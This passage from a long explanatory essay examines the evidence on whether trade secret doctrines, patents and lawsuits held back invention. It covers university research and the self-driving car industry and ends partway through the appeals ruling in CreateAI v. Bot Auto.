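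This is reasonable evidence that switching wasn't the only cause, but citations per patent don't measure how many inventions companies left unpatented. Contigiani and colleagues accept that some switching probably happened in complex technologies. These made up about two-thirds of their sample and include most of the technology in a self-driving car.

Engineers who change jobs bring ideas to their new companies, where someone may combine them in a new way. If the doctrine had reduced invention by keeping engineers in place, their patents should have contained fewer unusual combinations of technologies. Contigiani and colleagues found no significant change.

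An engineer who does excellent work can often get a better offer from a competitor, or use the possibility of one to negotiate a raise. If a court might block the move, she has less to gain from impressing competitors. She may instead work on inventions that are useful in other industries, where she could still take a job. After states accepted the doctrine, inventors in discrete technologies did produce patents that were cited in a wider range of fields.

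Contigiani and colleagues favour this last explanation, but their evidence for it is indirect because they didn't observe how hard engineers worked or what they earned. If they are right, the doctrine reduced invention by giving engineers less reason to do their best work. That differs from a chilling effect in the usual sense, where engineers avoid a project because they fear a lawsuit.

### Does stronger protection increase research spending?

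Supporters of inevitable disclosure argue that it encourages companies to invest in research. R&D spending is a useful test of this claim because it doesn't depend on whether a company patents its inventions.

In *A Spanner in the Works*, a working paper later published in the journal *Labour Economics*, Kannan, Pinheiro and Turtle (2022) found no significant increase in R&D after states adopted the doctrine. Companies in those states did increase capital spending by 3.5% and capital per worker by 5.5%. The study used more than 106,000 annual observations of companies between 1977 and 2011, according to ScienceBlog's *Your Boss Is Probably Not Losing Sleep Over Your Trade Secrets*.

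Kannan and colleagues use a model of pay to explain the shift towards machinery. When experienced workers can't easily join a competitor, their employer can pay them less. Young workers anticipate this and ask for higher starting pay. That makes hiring replacements more expensive, so companies buy more equipment instead.

The two studies of inevitable disclosure differ on which states adopted it. Contigiani and colleagues list seven states that had accepted it by 2010. Kannan and colleagues count 21 that had adopted it at some point by 2011, including six that had reversed their decision, according to Penn State, where Kannan works. Some disagreement is understandable because courts often discuss the doctrine without clearly accepting or rejecting it, but it means the studies aren't measuring quite the same change.

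If both results are right, companies spent about as much on research as before but got fewer or less influential patents. Engineers may have become less productive, or their employers may have kept more inventions secret.

Ivan Png found evidence in favour of stronger protection in a 2017 study. Contigiani and colleagues report his finding that larger companies in technology-intensive industries spent more on R&D after their states adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act. This model law, written in 1979, gave states a common definition of a trade secret and common remedies for misappropriation. By 2013, 47 states had adopted it, at different times.

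In related work, Png found that companies making electronic accessories and general industrial machinery applied for fewer patents after adoption, while computer and office equipment makers showed no significant change. Trade secret law can therefore plausibly increase research and reduce patenting at the same time.

Png's results may differ from those on inevitable disclosure because the laws differ. The Uniform Act mainly helps a company sue people who misuse its secrets, while inevitable disclosure also restricts people who haven't, so it may do more damage to engineers' careers for each secret it protects. But the contrast may be weaker than this suggests, since Melero and colleagues cite a study by Png and Sampsa Samila in which skilled workers moved less in states that enforced trade secret law more strongly.

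Legal scholars also disagree about whether the Uniform Act strengthened protection everywhere. Hussinger (2026) notes in *Did the Defend Trade Secrets Act Spur the Reliance on Trade Secrets?* that some think it narrowed the protection companies already had under judge-made law. If that is true in some states, the extra research there can't have been a response to stronger protection.

Research on non-compete agreements suggests a trade-off between established companies and new ones. In *The Impact of Restricting Labor Mobility on Corporate Investment and Entrepreneurship*, Jeffers combined LinkedIn job histories with changes in how strictly states enforced these agreements. Stricter enforcement substantially reduced departures, especially in knowledge-intensive occupations, and fewer people founded companies in the same sectors. But existing knowledge-intensive companies invested more, so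 data on established companies alone would not show the harm to new ones.

### Counting inventions that companies keep secret

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 applied in every state at once, so economists have compared industries or states where they expected it to have a larger effect with those where they expected a smaller one.

Hussinger checked whether the annual reports of 7,590 listed companies mentioned trade secrets between 2011 and 2023. After the Act, more companies in industries that already relied heavily on secrecy mentioned them for the first time. The increase was largest in manufacturing industries that spend a lot on research. Among companies that had mentioned trade secrets before, only those in services did so more often.

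This may mean that companies were relying more on secrecy, or just that their lawyers had become more careful to mention it. It doesn't show whether the companies invented more. Hussinger found no significant effect on patent applications, which is some evidence that companies weren't replacing patents with secrets on a large scale.

The most direct evidence comes from oil and gas drilling. Some American states require companies to disclose the chemicals they pump into hydraulic fracturing wells, unless they can show that an ingredient is a trade secret. *Keeping Invention Confidential*, a 2026 study by Colleen Cunningham and Aldona Kapacinskaite, uses these disclosures to count secret ingredients in more than 47,000 wells drilled between 2014 and 2018.

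INSEAD Knowledge's *Want More Innovation?*, a summary by one of the authors, reports that after the 2016 Act, the share of wells with at least one secret ingredient rose by 22 percentage points in Arkansas, Louisiana and Pennsylvania, where existing protection was weakest. Companies did not use fewer new disclosed ingredients or patent less. They also obtained more secret ingredients from other companies, which suggests that legal protection made companies more willing to share.

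These results are good evidence that secrecy law can encourage companies to use inventions they might otherwise have held back. They are weaker evidence about research, because a company could have developed an ingredient years earlier and waited to use it until doing so felt safe. Wells with secret ingredients produced 26% more oil on average, but companies may have saved their best recipes for their most promising wells.

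The 2016 Act doesn't allow bans on job moves, so the benefits that Cunningham and Kapacinskaite found support protecting secrets, not restricting engineers' careers.

The table compares how well these studies distinguish a fall in invention from a switch to secrecy.

| Study | Main measure | Does it solve the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Citations after an engineer moves | Partly. Hirers showed little sign of patenting less after a move |
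| Contigiani and colleagues | Patents weighted by citations | Partly, and mainly for discrete technologies |
| Kannan and colleagues | R&D and capital spending | Yes for spending, but it doesn't measure what the research produced |
| Png | R&D spending | Yes for spending, with the same limitation |
| Hussinger | Mentions of trade secrets | No, because a mention isn't an invention |
| Cunningham and Kapacinskaite | Secret ingredients in wells | Largely, but for the use of inventions in one industry |

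None of these studies directly counts the inventions that engineers abandoned or never began. For software and robotics, the best available measure might be the number of new products or features, since companies have to reveal those to sell them. But that number would miss early research, and a company could launch just as many products with less original technology.

### Do bans on non-competes lead to more trade secret suits?

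Employers that can't enforce non-compete agreements might sue departing engineers over trade secrets instead. If so, banning the agreements would make it easier for engineers to change jobs but increase the risk that hiring them leads to a trade secret lawsuit.

*Can You Keep a Secret?* tests this by comparing trade secret lawsuits filed before and after states banned non-competes for some or all workers. In the long run, filings fell after a ban, even though more people changed jobs. A drop in suits that combined non-compete and trade secret claims doesn't fully explain the fall. It also doesn't seem to be due to companies giving up on secrecy, since they appear to have relied on it more.

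One possible explanation is that employers who expect people to leave protect their secrets better, for example by limiting who can see them. Employers may also be slower to suspect a departing engineer where changing jobs is normal. Filing counts leave out warning letters and disputes settled before anyone sued, so they don't fully measure the pressure on engineers.

When states endorsed the inevitable disclosure doctrine, suits over non-competes and trade secrets became more common. In a state that accepts the doctrine, our lidar startup would therefore be more likely to be sued if it hired the laser engineer.

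## Do patents and secrecy deter university scientists?

Much of the early work on self-driving cars took place at universities, where research could in principle continue while companies sued each other. American patent law gives university scientists almost no special protection, but patent owners rarely sue them. Most of the evidence on whether patents deter scientists comes from biology. It suggests that scientists usually ignore patents and have more trouble with people who refuse to share materials or data, or who share them only on restrictive terms.

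### *Madey v. Duke*

In the leading American case, the physicist John Madey sued Duke University for using lab equipment covered by two patents he personally owned. Madey had moved his laser laboratory from Stanford to Duke in 1989. Duke removed him as the lab's director in 1997 and he resigned the following year, but Duke kept using the equipment. The trial judge ruled for Duke, reasoning that patent law exempts experiments with no commercial purpose.

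The Federal Circuit rejected that reasoning in *Madey v. Duke University* (2002). It held that the exemption covers only research done "for amusement, to satisfy idle curiosity, or for strictly philosophical inquiry", and not work that furthers an institution's "legitimate business", even if that work has no commercial use. A university's business includes teaching students and attracting grants, so nearly all work in its laboratories falls outside the exemption. The court sent the case back to the trial judge without deciding whether Duke was liable, and the Supreme Court declined review in 2003.

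German law is more generous. It exempts experiments on the subject matter of a patented invention, and Germany's highest civil court has applied this exemption even to clinical trials with a commercial aim. A German laboratory could build a patented lidar without permission to find out how well it works or how to improve it. It would need permission to build one just to map streets, because it would be using the invention as a tool rather than studying it. An American laboratory would need permission for both.

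American universities nevertheless face few patent suits. A laboratory that sells nothing would owe little in damages, and a company that sues a university may offend scientists it hopes to hire or sell to. The research may also make the patent more valuable. State universities are largely immune from patent damages under the Constitution. If a university uses an invention on the federal government's behalf and with its consent, the patent owner has to seek compensation from the government instead. The Federal Circuit said that research under a federal grant might qualify, but not automatically.

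The chance of being sued, q in the earlier model of litigation costs, is therefore close to zero for most academic projects. Madey was an unusual plaintiff because he had fallen out with the university that was using his patents.

### What stops a project

In *Noncompliance, Nonenforcement, Nonproblem?* (2008), Eisenberg reviewed surveys of scientists and concluded that most academics were unaware of patents or unconcerned by them, and that access to materials and data mattered more. One of those surveys, by John Walsh, Charlene Cho and Wesley Cohen (2005), covered 414 biomedical researchers at American universities, government laboratories and non-profit institutes.

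Only 5% of the scientists regularly checked for patents related to their research, and 2% had started checking in the two years since the Madey ruling. Some universities had told their scientists to respect patents, but this made almost no difference. 5.9% of the scientists who had been told to do so checked, compared with 4.5% of the others.

Only 32 of 381 respondents thought they had used someone else's patented knowledge in the previous two years. Four of them changed their approach, and five delayed an experiment by more than a month. Materials such as cell lines, which scientists often request from one another, caused far more trouble.

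| Effect on research | Other people's patents | Problems getting materials from other academics |
|---|---|---|
| Delay of more than a month | 5 of 381 scientists in two years | About 1 in 6 scientists each year |
| Abandoned project | None of 381 in two years | About 1 in 14 scientists each year |

Other laboratories or companies had turned down 19% of the scientists' most recent requests. Refusals were more common where more laboratories were competing, but whether the material was patented made no significant difference. Scientists with business interests, such as a startup or licensing income, refused more requests, as did those who received many requests relative to their funding.

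Even a successful request could come with conditions. About 42% required a material transfer agreement, a contract that sets out what the recipient may do. Of the agreements scientists signed, 26% restricted publication and 29% gave the supplier some claim on later discoveries.

Walsh and colleagues also surveyed 93 scientists studying three proteins of great commercial interest, where patents should have caused the most trouble. About 3% had stopped a project because of a patent in the previous two years, while 30% had failed to get the last material they requested.

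A laboratory that doesn't share its cell line can stop a rival's project without threatening to sue. The rival stops because it lacks the cells, not because it fears a lawsuit, so this isn't a chilling effect.

The survey may miss some deterrence. Only 40% of the scientists contacted responded, and someone who had always avoided a heavily patented field might not count that as abandoning a project. In another survey, agricultural biologists on four American campuses said that the spread of intellectual property was having a strongly negative effect on research. But only 85 gave usable answers, and a general opinion about patents is weaker evidence than a count of stopped projects.

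Scientists also have more reason to worry about patents when their research is close to a commercial service. Earlier studies of genetic testing, which Walsh and colleagues cite, suggest that patent owners were more likely to assert their rights against clinical laboratories, and that those laboratories were more likely to stop the work.

### Citations after a patent is granted

Scientists sometimes publish a discovery and also apply to patent it. The paper usually appears years before the patent office grants the patent, so economists can compare how often other scientists cite the paper before and after the grant. Murray and Stern (2005), in *Do Formal Intellectual Property Rights Hinder the Free Flow of Scientific Knowledge?*, used this approach to study 340 papers published in the journal *Nature Biotechnology* between 1997 and 1999. By October 2003, 169 of them had a matching American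 patent, granted on average about three years after the paper appeared.

After the patent was granted, citations to the paper were 9–17% lower than Murray and Stern expected from the paper's age and the calendar year. The gap widened over time. It was clearest for papers whose authors all worked at universities or other public institutions, perhaps because readers already expected companies to patent their discoveries.

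To check whether patented papers would have lost citations faster than others anyway, Murray and Stern compared short and long waits for a patent, using only papers whose findings were eventually patented. They again found a 14–17% fall in citations.

This is hard to reconcile with the survey. If only 5% of academic scientists check for patents, few would notice when one was granted. Scientists at companies, who have more reason to check, may account for the missing citations. Universities may also have attached stricter conditions to their materials once they had a patent to license. Murray and Stern couldn't tell who had stopped citing the papers, and they didn't find the larger effect they had expected for patents on research tools. Their study is reasonable evidence of a modest effect, but not of scientists dropping projects for fear of being sued.

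### DuPont's mice

Patents can greatly affect academics when the owner enforces them. In the 1990s DuPont controlled patents on two kinds of genetically engineered mouse: onco mice, which are prone to cancer, and Cre-lox mice, which let scientists switch a gene on or off in a particular tissue. It demanded costly licences, annual reports on research progress and a share of the revenue from later discoveries, even from universities.

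The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) negotiated easier terms with DuPont for Cre-lox mice in 1998 and for Onco mice in 1999. Academics then only had to fill in a one-page form and pay a small fee, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016). DuPont could still profit from commercial uses of its technology under NIH's *OncoMouse® Agreement*.

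In *Of Mice and Academics* (2016), Murray, Aghion and colleagues used these agreements to test whether DuPont's terms had held back research. They tracked citations to the papers that first described 2,171 mice. The agreements covered 28 Cre-lox and 102 Onco mice but not the rest, which were mostly "knock-out" mice, in which scientists had disabled a gene. Scientists who use one of these mice normally cite the original paper, so citations measure use better here than for most discoveries.

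After the agreements, citations to the Cre-lox and Onco papers were about 30% higher than they would otherwise have been, according to *Économie de la science* (Aghion 2016), a lecture on the study. The increase was 22% in the first three years and 43% after that. Much of it came from newcomers. Citations by senior scientists who had not cited the paper before rose by 38%, while the rise among those who had was smaller and not statistically significant. The research that followed also covered more new topics. A survey of scientists already using the mice would have missed most of the people DuPont's terms had kept away.

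Murray and colleagues did not find that easier access made scientists less willing to create new mice, even though scientists would have less control over the mice they created.

The agreements eased the legal terms for both kinds of mice, but mainly changed the supply of Cre-lox mice. Before 1998, DuPont's restrictions had kept the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit supplier of research mice, from distributing them. The laboratory was already distributing Onco mice, so the 1999 agreement mainly removed the legal risk of using those. Citations rose by 47% for Cre-lox mice and 27% for Onco mice. This suggests that DuPont's legal terms deterred some research even where scientists could get the mice, and that restricting the supply as well deterred more. But the sample included only 28 Cre-lox mice, so the difference between the two figures is uncertain.

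The University of Utah had a patent on knock-out technology too, but it didn't enforce the patent, and scientists shared the mice freely. How DuPont used its patents therefore seems to have mattered more than the fact that it had them. If DuPont's patents were valid, the lost research was an effect of the patents themselves and not a chilling effect.

### Celera's genes and patented genes

Two studies of human genes, both involving the economist Heidi Williams, help separate the effect of a patent from the effect of restricting access.

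The first concerns the race to sequence the human genome, or read the order of the chemical units in its DNA. A public project, the Human Genome Project, put its results online within 24 hours. The company Celera published its own draft in 2001 and then stopped sequencing. It used a contract to protect the genes that only it had sequenced. Academics could use the data for free in non-commercial research, but they couldn't pass it on, and anyone who wanted to sell a product based on it had to negotiate a licence. Celera also sold fuller access, at a reported $7,500 to $15,000 for each university laboratory and $5 million to $15 million a year for drug companies. By 2003 the public project had sequenced all of those genes too, which ended the restrictions.

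Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, examined 27,882 genes, of which Celera had held 1,682. By 2009, Celera's genes had averaged 1.2 scientific publications each, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in 2001. About 3% of Celera's genes were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others.

Part of this gap arose because the public project had targeted medically important genes first, leaving Celera with less promising ones. After allowing for how much scientists had published about each gene before 2001, Williams estimated that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20–30%.

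She also compared 1,047 Celera genes that became public in 2002 with 635 that became public in 2003. Scientists had shown similar interest in the two groups beforehand. Once the second group was public, scientists published about as much on it each year as on the first, but knowledge about it stayed roughly a year behind, even though everyone had known the restriction would be temporary.

Williams did not estimate whether Celera did more harm than good. The public project sped up after Celera began competing with it, so all genome research may have started sooner.

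The second study, Sampat and Williams's *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019), found no such effect from patents. It matched the gene sequences in patent applications to later research and commercial investment. Patented genes had looked more valuable than other genes even before they were patented, so simply comparing the two groups would be misleading. The study compared genes in granted applications with genes in rejected ones, and also used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others. Both methods suggested that gene patents had, on average, no important effect on later research or products.

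Patents and contracts restrict scientists in different ways. Anyone can read a patented gene's sequence, and a patent owner who objects to an academic's experiment has to find out about it and then decide to sue. Celera's contracts set conditions on the use of its data from the start. A scientist could not combine the data with other data and post the result online, and a company had to start negotiating before it could sell a test.

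That probably explains much of the contrast, though neither study tests it directly. Some scientists may have ignored Celera's genes because they weren't in the public databases they normally used. Celera was also applying for patents on its genes. Most of those applications failed, but researchers couldn't have known at the time that they would. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that nobody can patent a naturally occurring DNA sequence just by isolating it, so American gene patents matter much less now.

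### Data and vehicles in driving research

If the pattern in biology holds for self-driving cars, patents will trouble university researchers less than a lack of data and equipment. A biologist with the right cell line can often repeat a rival's experiment, but a university team can't repeat the millions of miles of driving that companies have recorded. Those companies can keep the data secret without threatening to sue anyone.

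Vehicles are less of an obstacle for researchers than they used to be. The lidar on many early research cars cost about $75,000, but sensors have become much cheaper. Researchers can also test software in simulators such as CARLA, which is free and open source. Simulators are less useful for studying how real people behave on the road, and companies' recordings are most valuable for that purpose.

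Some companies share part of their data. Waymo released its Open Dataset in 2019, and in 2021 it added more than 570 hours of recordings showing how cars, cyclists and pedestrians move around one another. The licence allows non-commercial research, teaching and publication, but researchers can't redistribute the data freely or use it, or models trained on it, to operate vehicles on the road. Waymo also provides software for working with the data. Part of that software comes with a patent licence that applies only if people use the software with the dataset and follow the dataset's terms.

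These terms are similar to Celera's. A doctoral student can train a model to predict when pedestrians will step into the road, and publish the results. If she then founds a company, she can't put that model in a car. She has to train a new one on data she collects or buys, which may be too expensive for a startup. The restriction therefore affects the move from research to product more than the research itself.

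Like Waymo's dataset, KITTI and nuScenes have non-commercial licences. Researchers in Karlsruhe and Chicago released KITTI in 2012, and a self-driving company released nuScenes in 2019. The company sells commercial licences for nuScenes separately.

Celera's genes were going to become public by 2003 whatever Celera did, so it makes sense to compare its contract with free access. Nobody else was about to publish Waymo's recordings, and without the licence Waymo might have released nothing, which would have left university researchers worse off. Nobody seems to have measured how much more research there would be if such datasets had no restrictions.

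Patents could still become a bigger problem in self-driving car research than in most of biology. University robotics laboratories often work for companies or turn into startups, which makes them more like the clinical laboratories that patent owners did pursue. The studies of biologists are therefore more relevant to a professor who only publishes papers than to one who is about to start a company.

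### Uber and Carnegie Mellon

Universities can also lose researchers to companies. In February 2015, Uber announced a partnership with Carnegie Mellon University, a leading centre of robotics research. Within a few months, Uber had hired about 40 people from the university's National Robotics Engineering Center, including the director. It reportedly offered some of them twice their salaries and bonuses of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In September, Uber gave the university $5.5 million for a professorship and fellowships in robotics.

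The engineers left because Uber offered them more money and the chance to put self-driving cars on the road. Lawsuits neither caused these departures nor deterred them. If the university had been able to threaten its engineers with trade secret claims, more might have stayed, but only because the law had made it harder for them to change jobs.

The center lost much of its expertise, but the engineers kept working on self-driving cars. The main change was that Uber could keep others from using their results by keeping them secret. It didn't always do so, and a research group it set up in Toronto in 2017 under the computer scientist Raquel Urtasun published many papers.

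The timing also makes it harder to measure the effects of *Waymo v. Uber*. If university research on self-driving cars slowed after Waymo sued in 2017, the lawsuit might seem to be the cause, even though companies had begun hiring away the researchers two years earlier.

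## Did the lawsuits slow self-driving research?

The day after Waymo sued Uber in February 2017, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, said in IEEE Spectrum's *Waymo's Fight With Uber Might Be the First Shot* that he had warned for years of a patent war over automated driving. He said it could rival the one over smartphones, and predicted that companies would discover that others had already patented "trivial yet essential" parts of the technology. He gave the example of a Google patent on keeping to the left of the lane when passing a truck. He thought such patents could stop startups without a large defensive portfolio "from even entering the field".

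No patent war on that scale had broken out by late 2026, and many startups entered the field. It is much harder to say whether more would have entered without the lawsuits.

### Permits, money and patents

California keeps the best public records of who was testing self-driving cars. Its Department of Motor Vehicles has required companies to hold a testing permit since September 2014. Eleven companies had one in December 2015. By March 2017, shortly after Waymo sued, 27 did, according to GovTech's *California Reveals Rules for Fully Driverless Vehicles*. Hawkins (2017) reported 42 that October in *Autonomous cars without human drivers will be allowed on California roads*, and there were 62 by February 2019. The number grew by about one a month before the lawsuit and about 1.5 a month in the two years after it.

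The table shows selected years, each running from December to the following November. The number of permit holders for 2017 is from October, and the counts for other years are from early the next year.

| Year | Companies with a permit | Test miles on California roads |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 42 | About 500,000 |
| 2018 | 62 | 2.05 million |
| 2019 | 64 | 2.88 million |
| 2020 | 55 | Nearly 2 million |
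| 2021 | 50 | About 4 million |
| 2023 | 38 | Over 9 million |
| 2024 | 31 | 4.5 million |

Test miles quadrupled in the year that Waymo and Uber settled, according to California DMV (2019). The number of test cars tripled, from 285 in October 2017 to the 859 that The Detroit Bureau reported in early 2020. If fear of being sued held companies back in those years, other factors far outweighed it.

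Fewer companies were entering the field by 2019, when the DMV issued only six new permits, according to Insurance Journal (2020). The number of permit holders then fell by about half over five years. Lawsuits probably didn't cause this fall, because it began three years after Waymo sued and the remaining companies drove much further. An article republished by techyes said fewer companies were testing in 2021 because of mergers and acquisitions. The number of American car makers fell in a similar way after 1909.

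The drop in test miles in 2024 has other explanations too. Cruise, the self-driving company owned by General Motors, had stopped testing after an accident in October 2023. Waymo was also carrying more paying passengers, and companies don't have to report miles driven under a commercial permit. Test miles rose above 9 million again in 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026).

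These records are a rough measure of research. A permit doesn't require a company to test, and California DMV (2020) reported that 24 permit holders had not tested on public roads in 2019. The records also exclude simulations and tests on private tracks or in other states. A company that got its permit in October 2017 had probably decided to build a self-driving car before Waymo sued. There is also no comparison group, since every developer could have known about the case.

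Large investors kept putting money into the field. SoftBank's Vision Fund agreed to invest $2.25 billion in Cruise three months after Waymo and Uber settled. In February 2019, two startups that former Google engineers had helped found, Nuro and Aurora, raised $940 million and $530 million. Investors were becoming more sceptical by early 2020, but The Detroit Bureau attributed this to doubts about when the cars would be ready for commercial use. These few large deals can't show whether small teams found it harder to raise early funding.

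Patent applications are even less useful as evidence. The European Patent Office found that applications for self-driving technology more than quadrupled between 2011 and 2017, while applications in all fields rose by 16%. Most of that increase came before the lawsuit. A later increase would be hard to interpret, because companies that fear being sued may patent more, as chip manufacturers did in the 1980s and 1990s.

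### Engineers who left Google and Uber

Waymo's suit should have most worried engineers who had worked for Google or Uber and wanted to start a self-driving company, but several of them still started one.

| Company | Where founders had worked | Founded | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuro | Google | 2016 | Won California permits for driverless delivery vehicles |
| Aurora | Google, Tesla and Uber | 2017 | Bought Uber's self-driving unit, then put driverless trucks on Texas roads in 2025 |
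| Ike | Otto and Uber | 2018 | Nuro bought it in 2020 |
| Kodiak | Google, Otto and Uber | 2018 | Began supplying driverless trucks to a Texas oilfield company |
| Waabi | Uber | 2021 | Is developing self-driving trucks |

Kodiak is the most striking example. Its co-founder Don Burnette had left Google to help Anthony Levandowski start Otto, a self-driving truck company that Uber later bought. Burnette left Uber in 2018, soon after the settlement, and started Kodiak to develop self-driving trucks again. It had raised $40 million by August, even though Waymo was developing trucks of its own.

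Waymo doesn't appear to have sued any of these five companies, which fits its statement that it objected to unlawful conduct, not competition. An engineer who took no files could reasonably conclude that leaving was safe.

But these founders were not typical engineers. Chris Urmson of Aurora had run Google's self-driving project, and investors would have paid for almost any legal defence he needed. Ganco and colleagues' model of job moves predicts that people with the best prospects elsewhere will leave despite the threat of a lawsuit, while others stay. Nobody seems to have published how many ordinary engineers left Waymo before and after 2017, so it isn't known whether they stayed, as the model predicts.

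### Who sued whom

Most of the lawsuits over self-driving technology that followed were not between a dominant company and a newcomer that had developed its own technology.

| Case | Plaintiff | Defendant | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tesla v. Anderson and Aurora* (2017) | Established car maker | Former manager and his startup | Recruiting and confidential files |
| *WeRide v. AllRide* (2018) | Startup | Startup run by its former chief executive | Source code and other secrets |
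| *Tesla v. Zoox* (2019) | Established car maker | Startup and four former employees | Warehouse and logistics secrets |
| *Velodyne v. Hesai* (2019) | Leading lidar maker | Growing competitor | Lidar patents |
| *Velodyne v. Ouster* (2022) | Lidar maker | Competitor of similar size | Lidar patents |
| *Ouster v. Hesai* (2023) | Lidar maker | Larger competitor | Lidar patents |
| *CreateAI v. Bot Auto* (2024) | Company that had left American trucking | Startup run by its former chief executive | Alleged trucking secrets |
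| *Carma v. Uber* (2025) | Small patent owner | Dominant ride-hailing company | Patents on matching riders with vehicles |
| Perrone's suits (2025) | Inventor's company | Seven car makers | Patents on robot software |

Tesla filed its suit against Aurora a month before Waymo sued Uber. It accused Sterling Anderson, the former head of its Autopilot driver-assistance system, of taking confidential information, trying to recruit at least a dozen Tesla engineers and destroying evidence. Anderson denied it. Under the settlement described in *Tesla Drops Lawsuit Against Former Head of Autopilot* (Korosec, 2017), Tesla dropped the case in April, before Aurora had filed a response. Aurora paid $100,000 and agreed not to recruit Tesla's employees until February 2018 and to give Tesla the results of a forensic audit of its computers. Tesla could order a second audit within the year.

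A company with three famous founders could easily afford the settlement. Aurora called Tesla's suit meritless, and its spokesperson told Korosec that Tesla had settled without looking at the audit. If the allegations were false, the recruiting ban had a small chilling effect because it kept Aurora from making lawful job offers for a year, though Tesla employees could still apply to Aurora themselves.

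Tesla's suit against Zoox had little to do with self-driving research. The former Tesla employees involved had worked in warehouses and distribution centres, and Fortune (2019) quotes Tesla as calling the theft "blatant and intentional". Zoox admitted that some new hires had brought Tesla documents with them. It paid an undisclosed amount and accepted an audit, according to Fox Business' *US self-driving car startup Zoox agrees to settle lawsuit with Tesla*. The case didn't deter Amazon from buying Zoox a few months later.

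WeRide says it removed its chief executive, Jing Wang, in January 2018. He soon founded AllRide and began recruiting WeRide's employees, according to Orrick's *Spoliation by Self-Driving Startup Leads to Terminating Sanctions* (2020). In April 2019 a judge barred AllRide from using or disclosing WeRide's source code, circuit diagrams and other alleged secrets (Jones Day, 2019). The injunction also prohibited destroying documents.

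AllRide kept destroying them. According to Crowell & Moring's *Autonomous Vehicle Competitors Resolve Trade Secrets Case Colored by “Staggering” Spoliation*, it let its email system keep deleting messages after 90 days, removed email accounts, wiped laptops and servers, and corrupted source code. Judge Edward Davila imposed terminating sanctions, which decide a case against a party because of its misconduct, and the companies then settled. No court decided whether AllRide's software contained WeRide's secrets, but an honest startup could avoid such sanctions by preserving its records.

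Lidar makers came closest to the patent war that Walker Smith expected. Velodyne, whose founder David Hall had invented the circuit that invalidated most of Waymo's 936 patent, sued the Chinese companies Hesai and RoboSense in 2019 and settled with both in 2020. Hesai's settlement included a cross-licence. In June 2022 Velodyne sued Ouster, an American competitor. Both companies were losing money, and five months later they agreed to merge. The merged company kept Ouster's name and sued Hesai in 2023, but the US International Trade Commission closed its investigation because Velodyne's settlement with Hesai required arbitration.

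None of this stopped Hesai from growing. It shipped about 500,000 lidars in 2024, mostly to Chinese car makers. Like Xiaomi's phones, many of its products were sold where American patents don't apply. An American lidar startup wouldn't have had that option. Velodyne and Ouster also spent money on lawyers when both had little to spare, but their larger problem was probably that lidar prices were falling fast while car makers ordered fewer sensors than investors had hoped.

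### Why was there no patent war over driverless cars?

Paul Perrone is an engineer whose company sells equipment for automating vehicles, and his patents cover a general-purpose operating system for robots. In November 2025 the company sued Hyundai, Kia, Mazda, Nissan, Tesla, Toyota and Volkswagen, according to RPX's *Autonomous Vehicle Systems The Focus Of Perrone Robotics Campaign* (2026). The suits are about driver-assistance features, which those companies sell in millions of ordinary cars.

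Until recently, a patent owner looking for money had little reason to sue developers of driverless cars, because a startup with 30 test cars and no customers would owe almost nothing in royalties. A competitor might still have sued to get an injunction, but most competitors had no sales to protect either. If that is why there were so few suits, there may be more as driverless taxis and trucks bring in more revenue, and Walker Smith's forecast could still come true, though later than predicted.

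Perrone's company sells products, so it isn't a non-practising entity. But the car makers could gain little from countersuing such a small business, so their defensive patent portfolios are of limited use. Perrone's company also seems to have outside help with its legal bills. On the day it moved the patents to a new subsidiary, the subsidiary pledged them to a litigation funder, a firm that pays for lawsuits in return for a share of the proceeds. The patents date back to 2006 and were near the end of their terms when Perrone sued, so he is probably seeking payment for past sales more than trying to block new research.

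Carma's patents are about matching passengers or packages with space in vehicles. Uber does this whether or not a car has a driver, so Carma's suit has limited relevance to self-driving research.

### CreateAI v. Bot Auto

The most informative recent case is a trade secret suit over self-driving trucks. Xiaodi Hou co-founded TuSimple in 2015, and in December 2021 the company ran a truck on public roads with nobody inside. Its board fired him in October 2022. The company shut down its American business the following year, moved into animation and video games, and changed its name to CreateAI. Hou started a rival truck company, Bot Auto, in 2023.

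CreateAI, formerly TuSimple, sued Bot Auto in Texas on 1 October 2024, according to Midpage's *CreateAI Holdings, Inc. F/K/A TuSimple Holdings, Inc. v. Bot Auto TX Inc* (2025). It argued that a new company could not have progressed so quickly without TuSimple's secrets, and it asked for a temporary injunction. Judge Sofia Adrogué denied the injunction in December after a two-day hearing. Shrake (2025) reported in *Traveling Oral Arguments* that when CreateAI appealed, its lawyer conceded there was no "smoking gun" but cited "a mountain of circumstantial evidence".

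The appeals court upheld the refusal on 15 September 2026. The blog 600 Commerce, which covers Texas business cases, summarises what the court said about each group of alleged secrets.

CreateAI's first group covered the arrangement of sensors on its trucks. In a 2022 presentation, the company had shown investors the type and position of every sensor, and anyone standing near a truck could see the sensors. The court thought an outside sensor array might be "no more secret than side-view mirrors" on an ordinary vehicle.

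The second group covered how CreateAI labelled driving data. TuSimple had used convolutional neural networks, an older type of AI often used to recognise images. Workers marked each person, car or hazard in pictures taken from trucks, and the networks learned from these examples. TuSimple needed separate networks for different sensors, each with its own labelled data. Deciding which categories to use and how to treat awkward cases took years, so the labelling rules could well have been valuable.

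Bot Auto used a transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT. Transformers can learn a great deal from unlabelled data by predicting hidden parts of a sequence, so Bot Auto needed far less manual labelling. It also used one network for every sensor. The court found evidence that CreateAI's labelling conventions were "of no use" to Bot Auto. Both companies sorted some things into "red" and "green", but the court didn't think this showed that Bot Auto had copied CreateAI's much more detailed system (Brown, 2026, *What happens to a trade secret when technology moves on?*).

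The third group was about safety. CreateAI pointed out that both companies' trucks had backup systems and similar steering requirements. The court replied that redundancy isn't a trade secret, and that a requirement describes what a product must achieve, not how to achieve it. This is much like Judge Alsup's objection to Waymo's claim over "Optics 101".

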